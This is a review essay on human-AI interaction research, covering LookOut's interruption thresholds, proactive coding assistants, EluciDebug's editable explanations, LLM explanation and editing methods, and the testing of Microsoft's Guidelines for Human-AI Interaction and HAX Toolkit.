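### Where the utilities come from

Horvitz describes collecting data from users only in the study of reading times. That study helped to set the timing of LookOut's offers, but it couldn't show whether the offers helped. Nobody compared people scheduling meetings with and without LookOut, so it is unknown whether users saved time, made fewer mistakes or liked it.

The utilities are just as untested. LookOut came with default values, but Horvitz doesn't explain how they were chosen. Users could enter their own, or skip the utilities and set the two thresholds directly. This gave users real control, but few people know offhand how bad an unwanted calendar window is on a scale from 0 to 1. Horvitz doesn't report whether anyone changed the settings or was happier afterwards.

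One solution is to measure utility in something more concrete. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, including Horvitz, 2023) uses programmers' time. It studies GitHub Copilot, which displays suggested code in grey whenever a programmer pauses. The programmer spends time waiting for and checking each suggestion. Accepting one saves the time it would take to write the code, minus the time it takes to edit the suggestion. Copilot should show a suggestion if its chance of acceptance is at least the time spent waiting and checking divided by the time acceptance would save. For example, ignoring the wait, if checking takes 10 seconds, writing takes 60 and editing takes 20, the minimum chance is 25% (10 / 40).

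This is a clear improvement on a scale from 0 to 1, but the researchers couldn't reliably predict how long a programmer would take to check a suggestion. Their best model explained only 13% of the variation, hardly better than guessing the median every time. They instead predicted whether the programmer would accept the suggestion. Using past records from 535 programmers at Microsoft, they calculated that Copilot could have hidden about a quarter of its suggestions, 95% of which the programmers had rejected. Mozannar and colleagues say it would take a user study to find out whether hiding these suggestions makes programmers more productive.

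They also found two reasons to be careful with acceptance. First, predicting it well takes information that ordinary usage logs don't contain. In a smaller dataset, 21 programmers had labelled what they were doing at each moment, such as thinking or looking something up. Adding these labels raised prediction accuracy from 62% to 84%, so Horvitz's principle about attention was evidently right. Second, acceptance is a poor goal. When the researchers used predicted acceptance to choose how much of a correct solution to show, the method often selected a short fragment from the beginning, sometimes a single word or symbol. People readily accept short suggestions because they contain less that could be wrong, but these suggestions also save less time.

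### Filters for unwanted offers

Later systems have also used thresholds. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a filter that uses signs such as typing speed and pauses to predict whether a developer will accept a suggestion, before the model generates any code. Al Awad and colleagues used the filter in a working coding assistant at their research centre, where nine developers were active enough to be included in the analysis. Requests to the model fell by about 35%, and the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%.

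The filter can't explain all of that rise. Developers had been accepting about 18 of every 100 suggestions. A perfect filter that removed 35 unwanted ones would leave 18 acceptances out of 65, or 28%. Something else must have changed between the two periods. Perhaps the developers had got used to the tool, were working on different tasks, or were more receptive to the remaining suggestions because they were interrupted less. A before-and-after comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

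*PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that closely resembles LookOut's. Its agent estimates how likely the user is to need help and how likely they are to accept it. The agent speaks up if the probability of acceptance is above a threshold, which depends on the probability of need and on how bad false alarms and missed help are. If the two errors are equally bad and the need is certain, the threshold is 50%. If the need is only 25% likely, the threshold rises to 80%. The agent reasons at greater length only in close cases.

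On a benchmark of 233 short records of user activity, 23% of the agent's offers were unwanted, compared with 50% for an earlier system. Little of that difference seems due to the threshold, because the untrained model underneath already had an unwanted share of only 27%. Its main fault was missing about a quarter of the occasions for help, whereas the finished agent missed about 1%. In a separate test of the thresholds alone, a fixed cut-off of 50% did better than the one that took need into account, which Fu and colleagues attribute to badly calibrated estimates of need. LookOut's rule would have had the same weakness, because even a carefully derived threshold doesn't help much if the probabilities that go into it are wrong.

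In this test, a panel of three language models judged which offers were welcome, and no user was interrupted. The panel did agree with human volunteers 89% of the time. According to *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development* (2026), a language model also simulated the activity records. That paper introduces the first benchmark for unrequested coding help based on real developers' activity.

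### What happened when programmers got help unasked

LookOut was never tested in a controlled experiment. A quarter of a century later, in *Need Help?*, a study presented at a 2025 conference, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran one on a chat assistant for programmers that made suggestions without being asked. The assistant timed its suggestions by simple rules rather than by computing expected utilities as LookOut did. It waited until the programmer had been idle for five seconds, left at least 20 seconds between suggestions, and offered help immediately when code produced an error. Each suggestion appeared as a one-sentence summary that the programmer could expand or ignore.

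The 65 student participants programmed for 20 minutes with this assistant and 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant, in random order. The researchers also randomly assigned each student to one of three versions of the first assistant. The standard version increased the share of test cases that the students' code passed by 18%. A version that could also preview its changes in the code increased it by 12%, as did a "persistent" version that waited only five seconds between suggestions and showed five at a time instead of three. All three increases were statistically significant, but the differences between versions were small relative to the uncertainty.

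Students' opinions of the versions differed far more than their results. Among those with the standard version, 90% preferred it to the ordinary chat, compared with 80% of those with the preview version and only 47% of those with the persistent version, which people called "distracting" and "annoying". Users of the persistent version opened more suggestions than users of the standard version but copied fewer into their code, although these differences weren't significant.

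A team that measured only test cases would have had little reason to reject the persistent version. Releasing it would probably have been a mistake, because an employee who had to use an annoying assistant for months would try to turn it off, even if a volunteer would put up with it for 20 minutes. A team can learn about this problem from ratings but not from a short test of productivity.

The experiment's main weakness is its comparison with an ordinary chat assistant that couldn't see the students' code. Students had to paste in their code or describe it, and one called the chat "pretty useless" for that reason. Some of the 12 to 18% must come from the assistant's access to the code, but the study can't show how much. A fairer baseline would be an assistant that has full access to the code but responds only when asked.

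Professionals at work were less welcoming. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, added unrequested suggestions about code quality to a commercial programming environment, and 15 developers used it for five days on their own projects. The study had no control group. The assistant made 229 offers at three kinds of moment. Developers opened 52% of the offers made after a commit, which saves a finished piece of work to the project's history, and 46% of those made after they had given the AI an unclear instruction. They opened 31% of the offers made just after they had turned down an edit by the AI, and actively dismissed 62%.

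That last result is an example of a wrong guess about a goal. By the time they rejected an edit, the developers mostly had something specific in mind, and one of them felt that the offers of another suggestion were "like advertisement". The designers had reasonably supposed that someone who rejects an edit still has a problem to solve and might welcome another suggestion.

Kuo and colleagues also report that developers took 45 seconds on average to accept or copy a suggestion they hadn't requested, compared with 101 seconds for one they had. They attribute the difference to efficiency, but it could equally mean that people ask for help with harder problems. Two thirds of participants thought the feature helped them finish tasks faster, but only 27% rated its suggestions as reliable. The number of machines in active use fell from 18 to 8 by the fifth day.

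A dismissal shows that an offer was unwelcome but not how much it disrupted the user's work. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. Suppose a wanted suggestion saves five minutes. By Horvitz's formula, an interruption that takes 10 minutes to recover from is justified only if the developer is at least 67% likely to want the suggestion. If recovery takes 45 minutes, the threshold rises to 90%. A small grey hint surely takes less time to recover from, but the right threshold could still differ a lot within one person's working day.

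*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws 14 principles from 106 studies of people and agents. It advises designers to make agents respond by default and to keep non-urgent interruptions to a minimum. This is good advice when a developer is in the middle of a security problem, but it is less obviously right just after a commit, when developers took up about half of the offers.

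## EluciDebug: explanations that users can edit

LookOut's users could adjust the confidence level at which it acted. EluciDebug let users change the evidence behind its predictions. It was a prototype that looked like an email program and sorted messages into folders by topic. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) describe an intended user, an engineer called Alice, who wants email from her colleague Bob to go into her sports folder if it mentions hockey, into her project folder if it concerns their work, and otherwise into a folder for Bob.

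People usually teach a program this sort of thing by labelling examples, here by moving messages into the right folders. But labelling one of Bob's hockey messages as "sports" doesn't tell the program whether the topic or the sender was the reason. By the time Alice has enough messages from Bob to make that clear, the hockey season may be over. With EluciDebug, she could see which words the program relies on and correct them.

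### Two principles in seven parts

Kulesza and colleagues start from two principles, explainability and correctability. The system should accurately explain the reasons for each prediction, and users should be able to explain corrections back to it. The first three rows of the table cover explainability, and the other four cover correctability.

| Part | What it asks for | Feature in EluciDebug |
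|---|---|---|
| Be sound | Don't describe the model as simpler than it is | A display for each message sizes every word by its actual effect on the prediction, and shows the effect of folder size |
| Be complete | Don't leave out information the model uses | A list of every word the classifier uses, and a confidence figure for every prediction |
| Don't overwhelm | Keep the explanation short and concrete enough to follow | The classifier starts with only ten words |
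| Be actionable | Let users correct the explanation itself | Users add words, remove them, or drag a word's bar up or down |
| Be reversible | Make harmful changes easy to undo | An undo button with no limit |
| Always honour feedback | Make sure corrections have an effect and keep it | A dragged bar changes the model directly, and later labels don't dilute it |
| Show incremental changes | Let users see what each correction did | Arrows mark rises and falls in confidence, and a grey background marks messages whose predicted folder has just changed |

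This list is much easier to build from than "be transparent", partly because most of it began as findings about users. For example, the rule about honouring feedback draws on a study of learning thermostats, in which owners gave up on correcting the thermostat when their corrections seemed to have no effect.

"Be complete" and "don't overwhelm" conflict. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues had studied this conflict two years earlier in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013). They gave 17 people up to eight song recommendations each, with paper explanations in one of four versions that differed in how accurately and how fully they described the recommender. The researchers expected the medium version to be the best compromise, but most of its readers formed some of the poorest mental models. Three of the four best mental models came from people who read the fullest and most accurate version.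 Readers of an oversimplified version, which explained each choice by a single feature such as loudness, gave the three lowest ratings of trust.

Only four or five people used each version, so these results are only suggestive, but they give reason to doubt the one-line explanations common in commercial products. Detail also had a drawback. People with the most accurate explanations closely studied the complicated sheet about each song and looked at the overview of the whole system only about half as often as people with the oversimplified version.

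Revealing the detail gradually may help. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* found that people who opened a detailed explanation step by step took in significantly more than people who got a summary, and reported a similar mental load. People who got all the detail at once didn't consistently critique the system any better than people who got the summary. Even so, users found the summaries most comfortable.

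### How a dragged bar changes a prediction

EluciDebug uses a multinomial naive Bayes classifier, a simple and long-established method for sorting text. For each folder, the classifier multiplies the folder's share of all labelled messages by the probability of each word in the new message, as estimated from that folder. It then chooses the folder with the highest result. The method is called "naive" because it treats every word as separate evidence.

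The estimated probability of a word in a folder is:

(*p* + *F*) / (total of all *p* + total of all *F*)

Here *F* is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's labelled messages, and *p* is a smoothing term, normally 1. Without smoothing, a word that had never occurred in a folder would have zero probability there, and a single such word in a message would rule the folder out. Setting *p* to 1 in effect adds one imaginary occurrence of every word. Statisticians call this kind of assumption a prior, because it represents a belief held before seeing the data. EluciDebug lets the user set this prior.

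Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which occur 40 times in total in the hockey folder and 40 times in the baseball folder. The folders contain equally many messages, so their size makes no difference. A new message about hockey contains two of the ten words, "tickets" and "rink". (The numbers are illustrative.)

| | Hockey | Baseball |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences of "tickets" | 1 | 4 |
| Occurrences of "rink" | 1 | 0 |
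| Probability of "tickets" | (1 + 1) / 50 = 0.04 | (1 + 4) / 50 = 0.10 |
| Probability of "rink" | (1 + 1) / 50 = 0.04 | (1 + 0) / 50 = 0.02 |
| Product | 0.0016 | 0.0020 |

The classifier predicts baseball, with a probability of 0.0020 / 0.0036, or 56%. The user knows that baseball isn't played on a rink, so they drag the hockey bar for "rink" up until its *p* rises from 1 to 11. This raises the hockey total to 60, so the probability of "rink" there becomes 12 / 60 = 0.20 and that of "tickets" 2 / 60 = 0.033. Their product is 0.0067, and the classifier now predicts hockey with a probability of 77%. To get the same result without the bar, the user would have to find and label hockey messages that contained "rink" ten more times and none of the other nine words.

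The edit also lowered the probability of "tickets" in the hockey folder from 0.04 to 0.033, because a folder's word probabilities must add up to 1. The arrows help users notice such side effects.

As the user labels more messages, *F* grows, and a fixed *p* would have less and less effect. EluciDebug therefore recalculates *p* to keep its ratio to *F* constant. If "rink" later occurred ten times in the hockey folder, its *p* would rise from 11 to 110. This follows "always honour feedback" quite literally, but it also means that a mistaken correction doesn't fade, so the user has to notice and undo it.

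### A model small enough to explain

The principles also limited which model the researchers could use. It had to respond to corrections immediately, and a full and accurate explanation of it had to remain readable. A designer can explain a neural network with a decision tree, which is a chart of yes-or-no questions, but the tree is a different model from the one that makes the predictions. An explanation that shows only the ten most important words of a model that uses 10,000 is incomplete.

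Kulesza and colleagues limited the model to what its explanation could show. They wanted users to see every word the model used, and decided that 50 words was the most they could show. In their tests, the classifier did no better with 50 automatically chosen words than with ten, so they started with ten and let users add more. Most teams instead train the most accurate model they can and then look for a way to explain it.

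### Thirty minutes of hockey and baseball

The researchers recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience. Forty used EluciDebug, and the other 37 used a control version without explanations or word editing, so they could only label messages. Both groups had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible. The messages came from online discussion groups about hockey and baseball. Each folder started with five labelled messages, and another 1,185 messages were unlabelled.

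Afterwards, the participants took a test of their mental models. They saw three messages about swimming and tennis that a classifier had learned from, and had to say how it would sort 12 others and why. EluciDebug's users averaged 15.8 out of 24, 52% higher than the control group's 10.4. Most of the difference came from words with no obvious link to either sport, where EluciDebug's users scored 6.8 out of 8 and the control group scored 2.8.

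During this test, the EluciDebug group could see a list of important words much like the one in the prototype. Part of the 52% therefore reflects only their ability to read such a list, though real users would have the list too. Few people in either group understood that folder size also affects predictions, even though the prototype had a bar graph specifically to explain this. On questions about folder size, EluciDebug's users averaged 1.8 out of 8 and the control group 0.6, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

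The researchers measured the classifiers with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines what share of the messages put in a folder belong there and what share of the messages that belong there the classifier finds. EluciDebug users' classifiers finished with an average F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the control group's. Each action by an EluciDebug user improved the score by 0.34% on average, compared with 0.16% in the control group.

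The per-action figure somewhat overstates EluciDebug's advantage, because its users' actions took longer. In half an hour they added about 35 words, removed 8, adjusted 18 and labelled 47 messages, or roughly 108 actions at about 17 seconds each. The control group labelled 182 messages in the same time, at about 10 seconds each. The final scores are therefore a fairer comparison. A standard questionnaire showed no difference in perceived workload, although that doesn't prove there was none. EluciDebug's users rated their version slightly more helpful than the control group rated theirs, at 4.8 out of 6 against 4.3.

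### The same labels with every word

In the control version, the classifier always used the ten words that best separated the two topics. Many text classifiers use every word they have seen, so after the experiment the researchers trained new classifiers on the participants' labels using all the words in the labelled messages. The result reversed, with the control group's labels producing an average F1 of 0.94 and EluciDebug users' labels 0.87. The control group had labelled about four times as many messages.

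With the same labels but more words, the control group's score rose from 0.77 to 0.94, so the ten-word limit had kept the classifier from using much of the information in those labels. The limit made sense in EluciDebug, which had to show its words to the user, but not in a version that explained nothing. The original comparison of 0.85 with 0.77 shows that editing helps when the classifier has to be small. For a team that just wants the most accurate filter after half an hour, 0.94 is the more relevant score.

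The 0.87 also weakens the case for EluciDebug, because this analysis used only the labels and left out the word edits. On average, the 47 labels alone produced a classifier about as good as the one the same users had spent half an hour editing.

The setting favoured labelling, though, because participants had over a thousand messages at hand and the two topics were easy to tell apart. Alice has only a few messages from Bob. When the researchers compared participants after equal numbers of actions, the control group never did better than EluciDebug's users, even with all the words. An obvious design would let people start by correcting words, then encourage them to label messages as these arrive. They would need the encouragement because the word tools seem to have distracted people from labelling. Three of EluciDebug's users labelled no messages, while everyone in the control group labelled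 at least 56.

### Rewriting a small neural network

*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes explanatory debugging as the first framework to base this kind of interaction explicitly on explanations. It surveys the framework's successors, many of which work with more powerful models, and finds no general method that satisfies all of the principles.

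*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent attempt, CoExplain, which is built for small neural networks. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.) CoExplain shows the network's behaviour as a decision tree, with questions such as whether a house is above a certain size. When a user rewrites the tree, the software converts it exactly into a new neural network. Further training can then improve this network, and the user sets how far the result may depart from the tree they wrote.

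The researchers randomly assigned 43 people to a read-only tree, a tree they could edit by hand, or CoExplain. The tasks were to predict incomes, house prices and heart disease. The researchers gave participants a guideline rule based on one part of the data and trained the network on another, so that the two would disagree. For house prices, people who could see the tree predicted the model's output correctly 62% of the time with the read-only version, 90% with manual editing and 88% with CoExplain. The researchers credit the active learning that editing involves, but a model that follows rules you wrote yourself is also easier to predict.

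On data that matched the guideline, editing raised the models' accuracy from 50% with the read-only version to 71% with manual editing and 76% with CoExplain. But accuracy fell from 79% to 60% with manual editing and 70% with CoExplain on the kind of data the network had originally learned from. Editing moved the model towards the user's view, which is an improvement only if that view fits the cases the model will be used on. CoExplain's automatic adjustments recovered about half of the lost accuracy and cut editing time from about seven minutes to just over three.

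CoExplain also seems to reverse EluciDebug's awkward result. To match CoExplain on the heart disease task, ordinary training needed 148 labels, which the researchers estimate at 16 minutes of work. But those labels came from the guideline rule, which the participants had in front of them from the start. Typing in a rule you have been given is naturally quicker than teaching it by example. People often can't state their rule, and in those cases labels may be the only way to convey it.

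### What carries over to large language models

CoExplain's trees had at most four levels of questions, and the networks behind them had about 150 artificial neurons. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, are so much bigger that nobody could read a complete explanation of one, but users can still edit several things around these models.

The prompt is the simplest thing for users to edit. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) is the closest equivalent of the EluciDebug experiment. In it, 37 people without programming experience each built filters for unwanted YouTube comments in three ways, with 15 minutes for each: labelling examples, writing keyword rules, and writing prompts for GPT-4. The researchers tested each filter on 100 comments that the participant had labelled beforehand. Prompts produced the best F1 scores, on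 average 0.11 above rules and 0.14 above labels, and reached 95% of their peak within five minutes.

After that, the prompts hardly improved. One participant pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, and the filter still let it through. Another couldn't work out why the filter had removed "Jessica is the best". Prompts are easy to edit and undo, but they fail the rule about honouring feedback. Dragging a bar in EluciDebug directly changes the calculation, whereas a sentence added to a prompt is just more text for the model to process and may have no effect. Although prompts scored better, participants showed no clear favourite when they ranked the three methods for real use.

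A language model can also generate an explanation of its own answer, but this is just more output and may be false. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests such explanations by having a model edit an input so that its own prediction should change, then checking whether the prediction does change. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The problem may therefore shrink as models grow, though success shows only that the model found a change that affects its prediction, not that it identified everything that does.

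Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and several prototypes let users edit those steps. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) presents Hippo, which displays the steps as an editable tree. The 16 study participants reported significantly more control with Hippo than with a simpler editable display, though this measure was self-reported. Conklin and North (2026), in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, propose a similar workspace for long conversations and have so far published a prototype and a plan for evaluating it.

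Editing a reasoning step is useful only if the answer depends on that step. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) examined the points where a small reasoning model's output began to express doubt. In about 43% of these cases, the model already had the right answer, and the check that followed left that answer unchanged 97% of the time. A user who deleted one of those checks would usually have shortened the text without changing the answer.

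The closest counterpart to EluciDebug's bars comes from researchers at the AI company Anthropic. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn another model's internal state, a long list of numbers, into text, and a second to turn the text back into numbers. The reconstructed numbers capture 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals. In one test, the text indicated that the model planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words, turned both versions of the text back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's state. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time.

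As in EluciDebug, the same text is both an explanation and a control. It isn't reliably sound, because it can contain invented details, such as a king who isn't in the original passage. It also isn't complete, because it describes the model's state at only one of its many layers. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports cases where secret words and planted concepts showed up more reliably in explanations of earlier layers.

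It is also hard to limit what these edits affect. Vitenko used the method to make a reasoning model check itself less, by replacing the predicted doubts at 35 places in one solution with a plan to carry on. This produced a single adjustment that Vitenko could apply to other problems. On a standard set of school maths questions, the model wrote 46% less text, and its accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points, because the adjustment suppressed necessary checks as well as useless ones. In EluciDebug, by contrast, raising the bar for the word "rink" mainly affects messages that contain it.

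A team that needs EluciDebug's guarantees today could let a language model propose the rules but leave the decisions to something simpler. Wang and colleagues' rule-based filter worked roughly this way, with a language model suggesting similar phrases and the user's list deciding what to remove. Chen and colleagues sketch the same arrangement for decision trees. The user can then read and edit everything that determines the result. Accuracy again suffers, since the share of unwanted comments the rules caught was 23 percentage points lower than with the prompts, and the rules were no more precise. That loss is probably too large for YouTube comments, but a bank that has to give applicants the true reasons for a refusal might accept it.

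## Microsoft's guidelines for human-AI interaction and how they were tested

Kulesza and colleagues wrote principles for one kind of system and built an example of it. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) introduced Microsoft's 18 guidelines, which were meant to suit almost any product, from a step counter to a search engine. Horvitz co-wrote the paper, and eight of the guidelines correspond to principles from his LookOut paper of twenty years earlier.

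### From 168 recommendations to 18

The team collected 168 recommendations from academic papers, press articles and industry sources, and compared the industry material with reviews and bug reports from Microsoft's customers. Three members sorted the recommendations into 35 concepts. The team then cut these to 20 by dropping concepts that were too vague to design for ("build trust"), too specific to one kind of product ("establish that the bot is not human") or not particular to AI ("display output effectively").

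Eleven members of the team tested the draft guidelines by looking for examples in 13 products. They merged guidelines that overlapped and removed some for which they found few or no examples. They also agreed that each guideline had to start with a verb, run to about three to ten words and contain no conjunctions. "Allow efficient invocation, correction, and dismissal" therefore became three guidelines, which makes sense because a product can be easy to invoke but hard to dismiss. The team ended up with 18 guidelines, grouped by when they apply: at first use, during use, when the system is wrong, and over time.

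The format makes the guidelines easy to check, but the emphasis on checking also affected which ones were kept, since a guideline had to be visible in the interface. Amershi and colleagues left out Horvitz's principle of choosing an action by its costs, benefits and uncertainties because developers have to apply it in the model. LookOut's threshold is calculated this way. The final set does include "Time services based on context", but a designer could follow that guideline without learning that a formula for it exists.

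### What 49 practitioners found in 20 products

The researchers recruited 49 people through design mailing lists at a large software company. Most were researchers or designers, and 11 were interns from various universities. Each person took one AI feature of a product they knew, such as route planning in a navigation app, and looked for places where it followed or broke each guideline. The study covered two popular products in each of ten categories. After removing duplicates and misunderstandings, the researchers had 785 responses: 313 applications of a guideline, 277 violations, 89 cases in between and 106 judgements that a guideline didn't apply.

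Participants found examples of nearly every guideline in every category. The exceptions included "Scope services when in doubt" in the social networks and "Update and adapt cautiously" in the activity trackers. Both guidelines are hard to observe in an hour, since a user can't easily tell when a system is in doubt.

The guideline "Make clear why the system did what it did" had one of the highest numbers of violations and one of the lowest numbers of "does not apply" ratings. Practitioners could imagine where an explanation would go, but often couldn't find one. "I have no idea why this is being shown to me," one wrote about a shopping site.

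Participants also rated how clear each guideline was, and the researchers counted 56 cases in which someone mistook one guideline for another. They rewrote nine guidelines and showed them to 11 more experts, most of whom preferred the new wording for eight of the nine. The guidelines on social norms and social biases got the lowest ratings for clarity. One participant thought that a navigation app couldn't be biased unless users were "biased against fastest route". Another noticed that such an app assumed everyone walks at a healthy person's speed.

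This is good evidence that the guidelines are relevant to ordinary products and that designers can mostly understand them and tell them apart. It may slightly overstate their relevance, because participants earned up to $20 extra for examples with screenshots. But nobody measured how well people worked with the products, so the 313 applications of the guidelines may have made the products faster to use, slower, or more irritating.

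### Two guidelines and the features that satisfy them

The guideline about explaining what the system did is the clearest example of transparency in the set. Participants found at least three quite different features that satisfied it. A shopping site had a "Why recommended" link beside each item. A music service labelled its recommendations by their connection to a song, such as the same artist or album. A navigation app put "Fastest Route" under the route it had chosen.

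These features differ a lot in what they need from the software. The navigation label only has to state the rule that the route planner already follows. The shopping link may have to trace a recommendation back to particular purchases or page views, which is more work and easier to get wrong. The guideline doesn't specify how much explanation is enough. One participant counted it as a violation when another navigation app called its choice the "best route" without giving the criteria. An email program listed the things that affected a message's importance, but a participant counted this as a violation too, because the list didn't show whether they all counted equally, as EluciDebug's bars would have.

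The guideline "Support efficient correction" illustrates user control. When a navigation app saved the wrong parking spot, the user could drag the car to the right place on the map. When a search engine changed the spelling of a query, the user could return to the original with one click. A voice assistant displayed "Tap to Edit" under a new reminder. Microsoft's *Guideline 9* page gives another example, in which a driver changes part of a suggested route to avoid construction work. An activity tracker did not follow the guideline because its user could delete a step count but not correct it.

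These features each repair a single output and need not change what the system does next time. A search engine could miscorrect the same surname every day and still satisfy the guideline, as long as it linked back to the original query. Other guidelines, including "Learn from user behavior" and "Provide global controls", cover lasting effects. Separating the guidelines made each one easier to check, but a team that adopted only the one on correction could leave its users making the same correction repeatedly.

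### The HAX Toolkit

Microsoft created the HAX ("human-AI experience") Toolkit after product teams had trouble starting to apply the guidelines. Microsoft's *The HAX Toolkit story* describes three problems. The guidelines affected which data to collect and how to train the model, so it was more efficient to involve every discipline early. Teams also struggled to choose among ways of following a guideline. And they often discovered interaction problems late, when they were harder to fix.

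Microsoft's *HAX Workbook* is a spreadsheet for teams defining their requirements. It takes designers, engineers, AI specialists and project managers through five steps, starting with choosing the relevant guidelines. The teams that Subramonyam and colleagues interviewed had to arrange such conversations between disciplines themselves, often by ignoring their official roles.

The second tool, Microsoft's *HAX Design Library*, is a collection of design patterns, which are reusable solutions drawn from hundreds of examples in everyday products. One pattern for correction, "Switch classification decisions", would cover moving a message from "other" to "important". Another, "Local explanations", covers explaining one particular output. The third tool, the HAX Playbook, lets a team explore common failures of a natural-language system and plan for them early.

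Microsoft developed the workbook with more than 40 practitioners, tried it with product teams, and checked with designers that the patterns were usable and useful. These tests examined whether the tools suit people who make products, so researchers had to ask a different group to learn about the products' users.

### Surveys about two imaginary products

For *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) ran 18 surveys, one for each guideline. Two of the researchers had also helped write the guidelines. In a factorial survey, participants read short scenarios and answer questions about them. The researchers systematically vary one or more details in the scenarios.

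Each participant read about two invented products, called Kelso and Ione, that were identical except that one followed the guideline and the other violated it. In the survey on "Make clear what the system can do", for instance, both were presentation programs with a coaching feature. Users of one were told that it would comment on their speed, filler words and any inappropriate language, while users of the other were told only that it would improve their presentation style. The researchers also told some participants that both products worked well "most of the time", and the rest that both "sometimes" worked well.

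After each description, participants rated 13 items on seven-point scales. The items covered feelings (such as being in control or productive), several aspects of trust, and the product's quality, including whether participants would use it. They then saw both descriptions side by side, chose one product and explained why.

The researchers recruited 1,300 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Two surveys failed because participants didn't perceive the intended difference. After excluding people who hadn't read carefully, the researchers analysed 1,043 responses to the other 16 surveys, with 60 to 69 per survey. Overall, 87% of participants preferred the product that followed the guideline.

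The table gives some of the strongest and weakest results. The last column shows how much of the variation in a rating was due to following the guideline. The researchers call 2% a small effect, 13% a medium one and 26% a large one.

| Guideline | What the product that followed it did | Preferred it | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support efficient correction | Let users change a suggested slide layout | 56 of 60 | Control 32%, trust 20% |
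| Mitigate social biases | Included women and people of colour in image searches for CEOs and doctors | 64 of 68 | Trust 30%, productivity 30% |
| Make clear why the system did what it did | Offered an explanation of suggested charts | 64 of 65 | Trust 14%, reliability 14% |
| Notify users about changes | Announced changes to how it sorted email | 61 of 68 | Security 4%, control 3% |
| Remember recent interactions | Listed recent files when the user attached one | 60 of 69 | Usefulness 2% |
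| Make clear what the system can do | Listed what the coach would comment on | 55 of 64 | Performance 2%, not statistically significant |
| Show contextually relevant information | Explained acronyms as the user's workplace defined them | 40 of 66 | Under 2% on every rating |

Li and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking of guidelines, because the surveys described different products. The alternatives also differed in how bad they were, so a large effect may reflect an especially bad alternative more than the value of the guideline. One alternative was a slide program that didn't let anyone adjust its suggested layout, which would infuriate most people. The alternative to a list of recent files was the ordinary file window that people already use.

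The weak results are useful for designers. In the acronym survey, 26 people preferred the product that always used a standard dictionary. Some wanted to see every definition and choose for themselves, and others worried that the other product would make mistakes or read their private data. In the survey on social norms, 18 of 69 people preferred a writing assistant that announced "You made a mistake" to one that politely suggested an alternative. Several took the bluntness as a sign of confidence, which is worrying if the assistant is often wrong.

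Another survey compared an email program that held back notifications when it detected that the user was busy with one that showed them all immediately. On average, participants expected to feel more in control with the first program, even though it decided for them when to show notifications. Five people preferred the second because they wanted control. Asking people how much control they feel is evidently a poor substitute for checking whether they can steer the system.

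The result for explanations is the most troubling. People trusted the product more when the scenario said an explanation was available, even though it didn't show one. The increase was very slightly larger when the AI performed badly. Appropriate reliance would require roughly the opposite, with explanations helping people notice that the worse product deserves less trust. Li and colleagues warn that designers could inflate trust this way. Even a meaningless explanation might have the same effect, at least until someone read it.

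One of the failed surveys also casts doubt on the practitioners' check in 2019, because it suggests that experts can approve a feature that means nothing to users. The survey covered the guideline "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do". One product introduced its suggestions with "Here are designs you might like" and the other with "Here are designs you will like". Of 60 attentive participants, 22 couldn't tell the descriptions apart, and another 20 noticed the different word but didn't take it as a sign of how well the product worked. Yet a practitioner in the earlier study had cited a very similar phrase, "we think you'll like", as a clear application of this guideline.

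Participants read descriptions of products instead of using them, so the results may not fully apply to real products. Earlier research has found that attitudes in factorial surveys do predict behaviour, but these participants were predicting how they would feel about software they had never used, and the study did not measure time or errors. They also read about both versions, while a real user normally gets only one and may never notice what is missing. Changing a few words about the AI's performance mostly made no difference to a guideline's effect, and Li and colleagues suspect that a sentence can't reproduce the frustration of using a bad product. The participants were also more supportive of AI than the American public, with 82% in favour of its development.

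The researchers intended the method for comparing designs before anyone builds them. It seems well suited to that, because surveying about 70 people is much cheaper than building a working AI feature.

### Differences between users

*Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans* (Anderson, Li and colleagues, 2021) examined whether features helped some people more than others, a difference that averages can hide. It used data from 1,016 of the same participants, who had also filled in a questionnaire on how they solve problems with technology. The questionnaire covered five styles: attitude to risk, confidence with computers, whether people use technology for tasks or for fun, whether they gather all the information before acting, and whether they learn step by step or by tinkering. For each style, the researchers split participants into two groups at the median and compared their ratings.

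They found 112 differences between groups. Attitude to risk accounted for 33 of these, and in 30 of them the risk-averse participants gave the lower ratings. In four of the 33 cases, following the guideline closed a gap between the groups. In 16, it raised both groups' ratings but made the gap between them significant. In the other 13, the groups differed with both versions of the product.

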